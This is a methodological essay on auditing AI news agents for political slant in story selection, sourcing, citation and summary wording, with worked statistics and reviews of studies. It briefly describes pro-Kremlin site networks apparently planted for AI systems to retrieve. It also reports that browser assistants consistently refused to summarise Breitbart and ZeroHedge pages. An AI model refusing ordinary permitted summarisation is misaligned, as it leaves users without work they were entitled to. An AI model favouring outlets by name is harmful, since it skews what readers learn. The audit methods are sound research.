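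An auditor can use the overlap between two pools of stories to estimate how many stories both miss. Suppose the agency feeds contain 300 stories that damage a party, the official records contain 200, and 100 appear in both. Half the stories in the records are also in the feeds, so the feeds probably hold about half of all such stories, which puts the total near 600. The two pools together hold 400, so about 200 are missing from both. This assumes that a story's presence in one pool doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. In practice a big scandal is likely to be in both, so the real total is probably higher. It is safest to run the comparison on several pools and give most weight to a gap that appears in all of them.

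### Sixty stories against forty

Next, coders mark whom each story in the pool helps or harms. They can ask whether a party's press officer would want it to run, with "neither" as a possible answer. Coders should read a short, plain summary without knowing whether the outlet published the story, because that could influence their answer. If a language model does the coding, the auditor should replace the names of parties and politicians with placeholders. Hoxha and Qirici cite experiments by Elbouanani and others in which models judged the tone of identical phrases differently depending on the politician named, and using made-up names reduced the effect. For RuntimeWire, which covers technology, the auditor would compare companies and check whether stories that damage OpenAI are published as often as stories that damage its rivals.

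Suppose the pool for an invented outlet contains 200 stories that damage party A and 200 that damage party B. The outlet ran 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, so the publication rates are 30% and 20%, and the gap is 10 percentage points. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 points, which puts the gap between roughly 2 and 18 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the range runs from a tilt that few readers would notice to one that would change their view of both parties. But the calculation says nothing about why the gap exists.

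Party A might simply have had worse scandals. The coders could grade each story as serious or minor, again without knowing which ones ran, and get this result:

| Stories damaging to the party | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50 of 100 published (50%) | 25 of 50 published (50%) |
| Minor | 10 of 100 published (10%) | 15 of 150 published (10%) |
| All | 60 of 200 published (30%) | 40 of 200 published (20%) |

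Here the outlet treated the parties alike. It ran half of the serious stories and a tenth of the minor ones about each party, and the gap in overall rates comes entirely from A's larger number of serious scandals. Equal overall rates can also hide unequal treatment. If the outlet had run 40 of A's serious stories and 35 of B's, with the minor ones unchanged, both parties would have an overall rate of 25%, even though it ran 40% of A's serious stories and 70% of B's. Both conclusions depend on how coders grade the stories, and coders who instinctively find one party's offences more serious would hide the slant the test is meant to detect.

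The margin of error also assumes that the outlet decided on each story separately. A scandal tends to produce several related stories, and an outlet that covers the first will often cover the next. If each party's 200 stories came from 50 scandals with four stories each, and the outlet ran either all four or none, it made only 50 decisions per party. The gap is still 10 points, but the range widens to between −7 and 27, which includes zero. Auditors should therefore count scandals as well as articles.

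Testers should also count the stories that flatter each party. Suppose party A is in government, and the outlet runs 30% of the stories that damage A and 20% of those that damage B. If it runs flattering stories at the same rates, it is paying more attention to A, as news outlets generally do with governments, without being hostile to it. The opposition could still reasonably complain that it gets less attention.

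Counting published stories also gives a lead item the same weight as a line at the bottom of the site. If the outlet's daily email included 24 of the 60 stories that hurt A (40%) and 6 of the 40 that hurt B (15%), the gap would be much wider than the one in publication. The auditor should record where each story appeared, how long it stayed there and whether the outlet sent an alert.

Timing also matters, but in a count of stories, one published the day after an election is the same as one published the week before. With production logs, an auditor can measure the delay between a lead's arrival and its publication. Without them, the auditor can use the time when another outlet or an agency first reported the story as a rough substitute for the arrival time. A longer delay for bad news about one party might be deliberate, but it might also come from slower feeds or from verification rules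 that hold back stories without an official document.

### Excluding whole subjects

An outlet's own rules can produce the same gap. Redazione Zero's charter bans crime and court reporting, and the invented outlet might have a similar rule. Suppose that court cases are the subject of 20 of the 200 stories damaging to party A and 80 of the 200 damaging to party B. The outlet rejects all of these and runs a third of the rest, whichever party they hurt. It then runs 60 of the remaining 180 stories damaging to A and 40 of the remaining 120 damaging to B, the same totals as in the example.

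Whether this counts as slant depends on which sense of "neutral" the operator claimed. The outlet applied one rule to everybody, so it passes a test of even treatment, but its readers still got a better impression of party B than the full pool would have given them. The auditor should report publication rates with and without the excluded subject. The auditor should also find out when the operator adopted the rule, because a ban in place since launch is easier to defend than one adopted a week after a friendly politician's arrest.

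The effect can be very large in a country where courts and politics overlap. In 1992 prosecutors in Milan began the bribery investigations that helped destroy the parties that had governed Italy for decades. An outlet with Redazione Zero's charter could have reported the resignations and election results but would have struggled to explain them without covering the arrests and trials.

A ban also leaves some decisions to the agents. If a minister resigns after a criminal charge, the resignation is political news and the charge is court news, so an agent has to choose a category. The auditor can run a swap test on this choice by giving the agent the same resignation many times, changing only the party, and counting how often it applies the ban for each party. A rule that looks mechanical in the charter could cover one party's ministers more often than another's.

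Narrower rules distort story selection less. Redazione Zero's ban on medical dosage information will rarely keep a political story off the site. An outlet could leave out crime stories about private citizens and still report charges against people who hold or seek public office. But an invented detail in one of those reports could ruin a reputation or bring a libel suit, so an operator who allows them would probably need a person to read each one before publication.

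## Testing which sources are used

Once an outlet has picked a story, an agent searches for material. For the invented tax cut, it might find the forecaster's report, the survey of economists, the ministry's press release and a dozen newspaper articles. The story will depend heavily on which of these the agent uses. Readers can see the sources a story cites but not the ones the agent found and left out, so auditors need a candidate pool for sources as well as for stories. The obvious pool is the agent's search results.

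### From search result to citation

A search tool returns a list of pages, usually with titles and short extracts. The agent opens some of the pages and cites a few. Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026), in *Robo-Reporters*, counted how many sources remained after each step. They built four agents with the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the same search tools. Each agent did 50 journalism tasks, from checking a single claim to looking for conflicts of interest, for 200 runs in all.

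The agents differed only in how they organised the work. One did everything in a single continuous process, and another went through five fixed stages. A third split the job between a researcher, a writer and an editor, and the last kept revising its work until it judged the result good enough.

| Design | Sources cited per task | Wikipedia's share of citations | Outputs with a source list | Score for documenting its method (0 to 1) | Accuracy |
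|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single process | 4.2 | 10.4% | 2% | 0.945 | 75.5% |
| Fixed stages | 3.0 | 16.1% | 74% | 0.500 | 76.9% |
| Researcher, writer and editor | 2.5 | 20.2% | 76% | 0.383 | 84.7% |
| Repeated revision | 3.5 | 20.3% | 32% | 0.962 | 70.6% |

The single-process agent found 15.0 sources per task on average, opened 6.8 and cited 4.2. It dropped more than half of its sources without reading them in full, so it had little information about them beyond the title, the extract and the name of the site. It cited 64% of the high-authority sources it found, compared with 42% of general news articles and 18% of personal blogs.

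Kraishan and colleagues could not produce these figures for the other three designs, because those designs ran on off-the-shelf software that handled searches internally and kept no record of them. Auditors should ask, before the audit period starts, for production logs that include every search result, since nobody can reconstruct the results later.

The two designs that usually ended with a list of sources looked the most open to readers, but they scored lowest for documenting how they had worked, so they gave auditors the least information. This difference barely shows in the overall transparency scores, which average several qualities and ranged only from 0.450 to 0.491.

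Wikipedia was the most-cited site for all four agents, and only 2% to 12% of their outputs acknowledged other perspectives. Some tasks, such as confirming a date, have no other perspective to acknowledge. But a fifth of the tasks asked the agents to assess sources or compare outlets' coverage, so even 12% looks low.

These results are weak evidence for choosing one design over another. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .066), although recalculating from the paper's averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about .02. Each agent attempted each task only once, and software scored the answers partly by matching keywords.

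With complete search logs, an auditor can work out which step introduces a tilt. Here is a month of political coverage at an invented outlet:

| Step | Pages from left-leaning outlets | Pages from right-leaning outlets | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool returns | 600 | 400 | 1.50 |
| Agent opens | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 1.88 |
| Agent cites | 180 (60%) | 80 (50%) | 2.25 |

The final ratio is the product of three factors: 1.5 from the search results, 1.25 from the choice of pages to open and 1.2 from the choice of pages to cite. An agent that treated every page alike would still have cited 50% more left-leaning pages than right-leaning ones, so correcting only the agent would leave the largest part of the imbalance in place.

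It is hard to say what the ratio ought to be. AllSides, a US company that rates the political lean of news outlets, has checked two popular news aggregators. Its *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025) found that 60% of 140 national headlines came from outlets on the left, 8% from the centre and 21% from the right. Its *SmartNews Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025) found 29%, 34% and 8% of 280 articles, with many of the rest from unrated outlets. Both aggregators carried roughly three times as many items from the left as from the right, so the invented outlet's ratio of 2.25 would look moderate beside them. The rates at which the agent opens and cites the pages it finds are easier to judge, because they don't depend on how much each side publishes.

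### What the search can reach

Part of the tilt in search results arises because many publishers block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. Some block only the crawlers that gather training text, while others also block those that fetch pages to answer a question. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block the crawlers that fetch pages for answers. At that rate, an AI agent could read about three in ten of those sites.

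Paywalls have a similar effect. If an agent can read only the headline and opening lines of an investigation, it may rely on a free site's rewrite and pick up that site's framing. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that models choose sources by availability, not credibility, which favours state-run media because they are free. The FDD memo grew out of a single routine query about the war in Ukraine, in which Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based broadcaster, dominated the citations. Al Jazeera has its own reporters, so citing it is very different from citing a Russian government site. But the point about access is sound, because when a strong source and a weak one cover the same event and only the weak one is open, the agent can't choose the strong one, however good its judgement.

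An auditor can find which publications the agent misses by running the outlet's logged queries in an ordinary browser and comparing the results. If the missing publications mostly lean one way, the operator may need to buy a licence or a news agency feed to restore the balance.

Some websites are published so that search engines and AI systems will find them. Researchers who follow the Pravda network, the best-known example, suspect that this is its main purpose. The network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and few people read them.

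Recent tests suggest that chatbots resist this kind of material fairly well when a question contains a false claim. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, with questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A month later, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026) reported less reassuring findings from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Both results can be true because a chatbot can reject a famous falsehood and still cite a state outlet on an ordinary question.

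A news agent often works in the harder conditions, taking in raw search results and writing about claims that no fact-checker may have looked at yet. Planted sites are most likely to be used when few other sites have covered the topic. Suppose a search about a protest in a small Moldovan town returns pages from five sites, four of them in one network. A rule that every fact needs two sources would approve any claim that appears on two of the network's sites. The Machine Herald's software, for instance, counts sources, which protects against planted material only if the software treats sites that share an owner or publish near-identical text as one source.

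### What an outlet's name does to a model's choice

CyberScoop's argument doesn't cover cases where good and bad sources are both available. In those cases models do consider reputation, and sometimes little else. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six companies. The researchers generated pairs of short news items on the same topic, attached the names of different outlets and asked each model which item it would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. The names came from 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. The researchers paired every outlet with every other and controlled for the order of the items, so a model that ignored the names would have picked each outlet about half the time.

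Most of the models favored some outlets over others. The standard deviation of the outlets' selection rates was about 21 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, 18 for GPT-4.1 Mini, and 8 for a much smaller Qwen model. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, although GPT-4.1 Nano's were stronger than those of the larger GPT-4.1 Mini.

Khan and colleagues then moved to real articles. They collected 3,855 news events from AllSides, each with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, and asked the models to choose one article per event. They repeated this under six conditions, which makes at least 23,000 choices per model:

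- with the outlets' names hidden
- with the names shown
- with the names shown and an instruction not to be swayed by preconceived notions about outlets
- with names swapped between two of the three political groups, in three versions

Showing outlet names increased most models' preference for articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices followed the names, so right-leaning articles did well under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models to ignore the outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

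Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, ran a similar experiment on citations, which is closer to what a writing agent does. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and counted which articles the models cited in their answers. Their index is

(L − R) ÷ (L + R) × 100%

where L and R are the numbers of citations to left- and right-leaning articles. The scores ran from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. An index of 10.6% means that left-leaning articles received about 55% of the citations. At an outlet that publishes 20 stories a day with four citations each, that would be 44 citations to one side and 36 to the other.

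Removing the outlets' names shrank the tilt, and swapping the names nearly reversed it. Six conventional ranking methods, which order pages by their relevance to a query, showed almost no tilt on the same articles. The models also seemed far better at identifying an outlet's politics from its name than from its text. GPT-4o correctly classified an outlet as left or right 99.8% of the time from its name alone, but only 63.6% of the time from an article without the name, compared with 50% for guessing.

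Dai and colleagues tried to reduce the tilt by telling the model either to keep its answer and citations unbiased or to analyse the political bias of each article first. Both instructions made the tilt worse in nearly all cases. Vague appeals to fairness may be the wrong kind of instruction. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, telling it to prioritise price raised the share of cases in which it picked the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. An operator might therefore do better with a rule the model can check, such as citing at least one outlet from each of two lists, but neither study tested such a rule on news.

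All the models in both experiments are now out of date. The newest of the 12 models Khan and colleagues tested, two versions of GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, and OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek have released later generations. The only evidence on how the preference might change is that it tended to be stronger in larger models, which gives no reason to expect that newer models have lost it.

### Reputation or slant?

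An agent cannot phone a witness, so it has to rely on an outlet's record. If one outlet gets its facts right 98% of the time and another 90%, the same claim deserves more trust when it comes from the more accurate outlet. For this reason, Dai and colleagues reject the simple remedy of deleting outlets' names from the material. Without the names, a model could more easily cite an unreliable or planted site.

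A preference for reliable outlets can also produce a political tilt by itself. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) examined ratings for the websites that two search-enabled GPT models cited when checking political claims. The citations clustered at NewsGuard's top reliability score of 100 and slightly left of centre on a scale of political lean, at the position of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On those ratings, a model that chose sources only for reliability would still cite a somewhat left-leaning set.

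An earlier abstract of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reported that models prefer "reputed" sources, while the 2026 version stresses that most models prefer left-leaning and centrist sources. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preference is desirable.

Some of their evidence is difficult to explain as sound judgement. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, although the organisation was the same. Several models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since. Some models favoured outlets with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. If a model recognises names more reliably than organisations, anyone who publishes under a name resembling a trusted newspaper's could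 benefit from the model's trust in that newspaper. An operator's software should therefore identify the outlet by its web address, not by the text of the page.

Reputable outlets can also be wrong together, as the New York Times was when it kept reporting that the Bolsheviks were about to fall. And a record of accuracy matters more for some questions than others. For the tax cut, it is a good reason to trust one newspaper's account of the forecast over another's, but not to leave out a conservative magazine's political case for lower taxes. An operator who promises accuracy can defend a preference for reputable outlets, but AutoPress promises a comprehensive view, so it has to show that the preference doesn't remove one side's arguments.

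Operators could judge outlets separately from articles. They could publish a list of outlets that meet a stated standard, such as correcting errors and naming their owners, and let agents draw only on that list. Software would then hide the outlets' names while the agent chose among the articles, and restore them for the citations. The list might be slanted, but critics could read and dispute it, which they can't do with a preference inside a model. Some slant would probably remain in the agent's choices, since Dai and colleagues still found a slight one with the names removed, and articles often reveal where they come from.

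### A label-swap test

The label-swap test adapts these experiments to a particular outlet. Before starting, the auditor sorts real outlets by lean and reliability, using ratings from more than one company, and fixes the list so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. The auditor then prepares two accounts of each of 100 events, with the same facts in different words, and asks the outlet's research agent to choose one. The agent sees each pair four times, so that each account appears with each label in each position. Each comparison of two labels therefore takes 400 runs. If the labels made no difference, each would be chosen half the time, whatever the quality of the accounts.

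Here are invented results for an agent with both kinds of preference:

| Label A | Label B | Agent chose the account with label A |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, left-leaning | Unreliable, left-leaning | 85% |
| Reliable, right-leaning | Unreliable, right-leaning | 84% |
| Reliable, left-leaning | Reliable, right-leaning | 62% |
| Reliable, left-leaning | Unreliable, right-leaning | 90% |
| Reliable, right-leaning | Unreliable, left-leaning | 77% |

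The agent prefers reliable outlets to unreliable ones by almost the same amount on the left and the right, which an operator could fairly call good judgement. But when both outlets are reliable, it chooses the left-leaning one 62% of the time, which reliability cannot explain. The last two rows show the same political preference, since the agent chooses a reliable outlet over an unreliable one from the other side more often when the reliable outlet is on the left.

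If the 400 runs were independent, the margin of error on the 62% would be about five points. Using the 100 events as the sample size is more cautious and gives a range of roughly 52% to 72%, which still excludes an even split.

Asking the agent which outlets it trusts could give a misleading answer, though it would be quicker than a test. Khan and colleagues compared models' stated rankings of outlets with the rankings implied by their choices, and found that agreement varied widely from model to model. Stated preferences were usually stronger than those implied by choices. The test should therefore use the AI outlet's own system prompt and the format in which its agents normally receive search results. If they see web addresses instead of names, the labels should be web addresses. Scores for perceived slant, like those that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected, cannot replace the test either.

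### Does a second company's model help?

Redazione Zero gathers its news with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which should help if the two make different mistakes. But Khan and colleagues found that whenever models had strong preferences among outlets, their rankings of those outlets were strongly correlated. None of the 12 models they tested came from Anthropic, so the finding is only indirect evidence about Redazione Zero's pair.

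They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It equals 1 if the rankings put every pair of outlets in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. Sixty outlets form 1,770 pairs, so two models with a hypothetical tau of 0.8 would put 1,593 of them (90%) in the same order.

That much agreement removes most of the benefit of a second model. Suppose two research agents each miss 40% of the relevant articles from right-leaning outlets. If their omissions were unrelated, both agents would miss the same article 16% of the time. But if the second agent misses 80% of the articles the first one misses, adding it only reduces the share the outlet misses from 40% to 32%.

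Training after the first stage can change a model's preferences among outlets, so a second model can be independent of the first. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that DeepSeek trained further had much weaker preferences than Meta's own version, with a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 19. An operator could run the label-swap test on several candidates for the second model and pick one that ranks outlets differently from the first, or barely ranks them. Giving the second agent a different search tool and a different list of feeds would probably help more than using another company's model, because two agents that read the same results can only disagree about what is in them.

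### Whether the citations hold up

All of these tests assume that a cited page exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The largest check of that assumption covered AI assistants, not news outlets. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The journalists assessed 2,709 answers, all from the free versions, and found some kind of problem in 81% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

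Sourcing was the biggest weakness, causing problems in 31% of the answers, while 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, and the EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing. Citations were often missing, misleading or credited to the wrong outlet.

The audit is more than a year old, and no repeat seems to have appeared. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reported that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026. The assistants have changed since the audit, and a news outlet can run checks that a free chatbot doesn't, so 31% is a poor estimate of any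 outlet's error rate.

The audit's method is more useful than the number it produced. The toolkit the EBU and BBC published alongside the audit lists faults an auditor can check for in each citation, including invented links, sources that readers can't easily open, unverifiable claims about where information came from, and syndicated articles credited to the wrong publisher. An outlet's software can catch dead links, but someone has to read the page to find out whether it supports the story's claim.

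To test for slant, the auditor should count faults separately for each side's sources. In an invented sample of 100 citations, the agent misreports 12 of 60 left-leaning sources (20%) and 12 of 40 right-leaning ones (30%). The ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be chance. The auditor would need a little over 300 citations, in the same proportions, for a gap of that size to exceed its margin. Comparing that many sources with the stories that cite them might take one person a week or two.

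## Testing the wording of articles and summaries

An article can draw on reliable sources from both sides, report each one accurately and still favour a party through its wording. Hoxha and Qirici cite research on AI-generated news in which the way a story was presented changed readers' perceptions even though the facts stayed the same. Slanted wording often consists of small choices that are each easy to defend but tend to help the same side. To find this pattern, an auditor can compare an article with the agent's source material, with left- and right-wing coverage of the same event, and with what the agent writes when the parties' roles are swapped.

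### How wording carries slant

"Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax, but a reader who sees only "death tax" has already read part of an argument against it.

Verbs of attribution can slant an article less conspicuously. "Said" reports that somebody spoke. "Insisted" hints at doubt, while "admitted" implies that the statement is true and that the speaker was reluctant to make it. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022) traces research on these verbs to the 1960s, when Merrill examined their use in Time magazine. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) found that partisan outlets used "admit", "acknowledge", "concede", "realize" and "know" when they attributed their own side's opinion to an opponent. A list of loaded words would probably miss "realize" and "know", but "the minister realizes that the tax cut won't pay for itself"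 presents the critics' case as a fact.

A writer can also drop the attribution altogether. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested language models on questions about documents. When a news article quoted a source's concerns, the models sometimes stated them as their own assertions.

The order of statements matters because readers tend to treat the last one as an answer to the one before it. "The minister denies taking the money. Prosecutors say they have bank records" sounds worse for the minister than the reverse order. Order also affects what a model keeps. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates represented speeches more or less faithfully depending on speaking order. Differences between party groups became measurable only after the researchers controlled for that order. If a parliament's largest parties speak first,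 a model that treats every party alike could still favour them.

Missing context is the hardest problem to see. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a language model edited an essay about self-driving cars and removed the discussion of their drawbacks. A reader of the edited version would have no sign that anything had been removed.

### Comparing an article with its source

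The production log should contain the material that the agent read. The auditor marks each sentence of the article as supported by that material, contradicted by it or absent from it. The auditor then lists the important facts in that material that the article left out, and counts the errors and omissions that help each party to see whether they are one-sided.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a large scale in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They studied browsers that summarise news pages, a task close to what an agent does when it rewrites another outlet's report. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right. In February and March 2026 they opened the articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked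 the built-in assistants for summaries. After removing failed attempts, very short articles and pages with only video or audio, they had 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries. OpenAI models and other software scored the texts, and people checked small samples of the scores.

On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge's summaries were the most accurate, at 88.3%, and Chrome's the least, at 76.6%. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. These figures look better than those in the EBU and BBC audit, but the assistants in that audit also had to find their sources.

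The researchers read 880 of the sentences themselves and found only nine entirely made-up claims. But each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries contained one. Misattribution was the most common error. A summary might merge "A said X" and "B said Y" into a sentence that attributed both statements to both people. Small changes of wording mattered too. One summary said that Trump had "not attempted" to reconcile with Nikki Haley or her supporters, while the article had said "few attempts".

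GPT-5.2 rated the slant of each text on a five-point scale from far left to far right. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral 94.7% of the time, but only 30.8% of ideologically biased articles got a more neutral summary. An operator therefore can't rely on a model to remove slant from its sources.

The direction of the change depended on the subject. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles got summaries more neutral than the originals, compared with 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, 33% of right-leaning articles did, compared with 45% of left-leaning ones. Averaging over all subjects would partly cancel out these differences.

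The researchers also measured each text's stance towards the two main parties. The table shows how often a summary was more neutral than an article that praised or criticised a party.

| Browser | Praise of Republicans | Criticism of Republicans | Praise of Democrats | Criticism of Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53% | 24% | 37% | 37% |
| Chrome | 40% | 24% | 38% | 33% |
| Comet | 31% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
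| Average | 41.2% | 22.6% | 34.9% | 33.3% |

On average, the browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats about equally. They toned down praise of Republicans almost twice as often as criticism of Republicans, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for topic, article length and the outlet's politics.

Making individual articles more neutral can make the whole collection more lopsided. Edge's summaries were more neutral than the original for 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge produced fewer ideologically slanted texts than the newspapers and broadcasters it summarised, but 63% of its slanted summaries leaned left, compared with 54% of the slanted originals. For Chrome and Comet, the share was 52%.

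The audit omits two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. An outlet whose agents met the same refusals would lose these sources, leaving no summaries of them to test.

### Does the Republican gap show bias?

Xia and colleagues looked for an explanation by reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise usually came from positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often part of the story's substance, so a faithful summary had to keep it. Articles critical of Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of the articles that criticised Democrats also praised Republicans, while 14% of those that criticised Republicans also praised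 Democrats.

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. The study used language models to score 408,464 episodes from six US stations. MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican positions more than they reinforced Democratic ones, whereas Fox News reinforced Republican positions more than it attacked Democratic ones. The association between praising one side and attacking the other was also three times as strong on Fox as on MSNBC. If articles follow the same pattern, a browser that treated both parties alike would process more removable praise from the right and more substantive criticism from the left.

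But the overlap between praise and criticism is too small to explain the difference between 33.3% and 22.6% by itself. Suppose the browsers toned down criticism at one rate when the article also praised the other party and at a lower rate when it didn't, regardless of party. To produce the observed averages, they would have had to tone down the criticism in 93% of the mixed articles and only 11% of the rest. The explanation could still be right, because articles also differ in how central their criticism is, which these labels don't capture, but twenty articles are too few to settle it.

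Xia and colleagues suspect some bias in Edge. It usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles that praised Republicans and 1.9% of those that praised Democrats.

A party swap would test the explanation directly. A researcher could take articles that praise Republicans, replace the politicians with invented ones and produce a Republican and a Democratic version of each. The researcher would put both versions on plain web pages without an outlet's name, because the browsers may react to the name as well as the text. If the way the articles express praise explains the gap, the browsers should tone down both versions equally often. About 150 articles per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Edge's between praise of Republicans and praise of Democrats. Detecting the average gap, 41.2% against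 34.9%, would take more than 900.

The researcher would also need to swap the parties in the scoring. In a sample of 100 texts, GPT-5.2's labels matched a human reader's 92% of the time for stance towards Democrats, but 82% of the time for stance towards Republicans. If the model misses faint praise of Republicans in short texts, the browsers will seem to have removed praise that is still there.

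### When a calm tone misleads

The browsers' summaries changed the emotion of articles more than their politics. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a calmer summary, while only 2.3% of those without anger got a summary that expressed it. Researchers disagree about whether calmer summaries make news more neutral.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which classifies biased sentences, counts alarming, hyperbolic or provocative language as a form of bias. It points out that publishers have a financial reason to use such language, because negative news attracts more clicks. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, argue that journalists choose or quote morally charged words on purpose, and that a summary should keep them. They built a summariser that kept these words without reducing overall quality.

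Both positions are partly right because the anger in a news report can come from the reporter or from someone quoted. A reporter who calls a decision "shameful" is giving an opinion, but one who quotes a bereaved mother calling it shameful is reporting her reaction. The browser audit can't separate these cases because Xia and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 only how much anger a report expressed, although they told it to ignore quoted views when judging ideological bias. Removing either the reporter's adjective or the mother's quotation would have counted as calming the text.

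Suppose a dam fails and kills 40 people after a regulator ignored three warnings. One draft reads, "Forty people died when a dam failed. The regulator had received three warnings and did not act." Another reads, "A dam failure has raised questions about oversight." Both are calm, but only the first includes the deaths and the regulator's failure, which give readers reason to be angry. A score for emotional tone could rate the drafts equally, so an outlet that filtered drafts by that score would have no reason to prefer the more informative one.

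To test whether an article understates an event, an auditor can list the facts that make the event serious before reading the article: how many people it harmed, who was responsible and what they knew. The article should include those facts and attribute any anger to the people who expressed it. Leaving out those facts usually helps whoever was responsible, which in political news is often the party in power.

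AI does not always make the news less fearful. The browsers reduced fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into 11.7% of those that did not. Most of the increases that Xia and colleagues examined came from condensing claims and dropping hedges. In one case, the article opened with a fire being under control, while the summaries opened with its outbreak. On immigration, summaries introduced fear into 22% of articles without it and reduced it in 17% of those with it. That difference could be chance, but an auditor should watch for it because fear about immigration tends to help parties that campaign on the issue.

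*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) tested AI rewriting meant to calm the news. The rewriting lowered the score for anger by about 29% and hardly changed the score for fear. The model replaced words like "outrage" with neutral ones, but a report about a war is frightening even in neutral words. By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that language models increased the emotional language in essays, while human editors barely changed it.

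Softer wording may not win over sceptical readers either. In *Can AI Debias the News*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had language models rewrite liberal news headlines, then showed the new versions to conservatives. Softening the emotive words had no effect on trust, but reframing the issue made the headlines seem more trustworthy and complete, without putting off liberals. Simulated readers based on six OpenAI models had responded as if the softening worked, so an operator who tested a new house style on AI readers could draw the wrong conclusion.

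### Comparing an article with left and right coverage

If an agent combines a dozen sources, or starts from one that is already slanted, an auditor can also compare the resulting article with left- and right-wing reports on the same event.

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) took 1,018 political events that left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets had all covered, and asked four models to summarise the centrist report on each in a neutral and objective tone. They then converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close each summary was to the left-wing and right-wing reports.

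Most summaries were about equally close to the left-wing and right-wing reports. The summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly closer to the right-wing reports than those by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but the difference averaged only 0.005 on a scale where identical texts score 1. With more than 1,000 events, even a difference far too small for any reader to notice can be statistically significant. The paper also contradicts itself about its better summaries, those closest to both sides. It describes them as more similar to the right-wing reports, then concludes that they align with the left.

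The method has no baseline for a neutral summary. If right-wing outlets wrote longer reports that covered more of each event, a fair summary could be closer to theirs. Zhang and colleagues could have measured this effect by comparing the original centrist reports with the left- and right-wing ones in the same way. The comparison between models is sounder because all four summarised the same reports, but all four models are now old.

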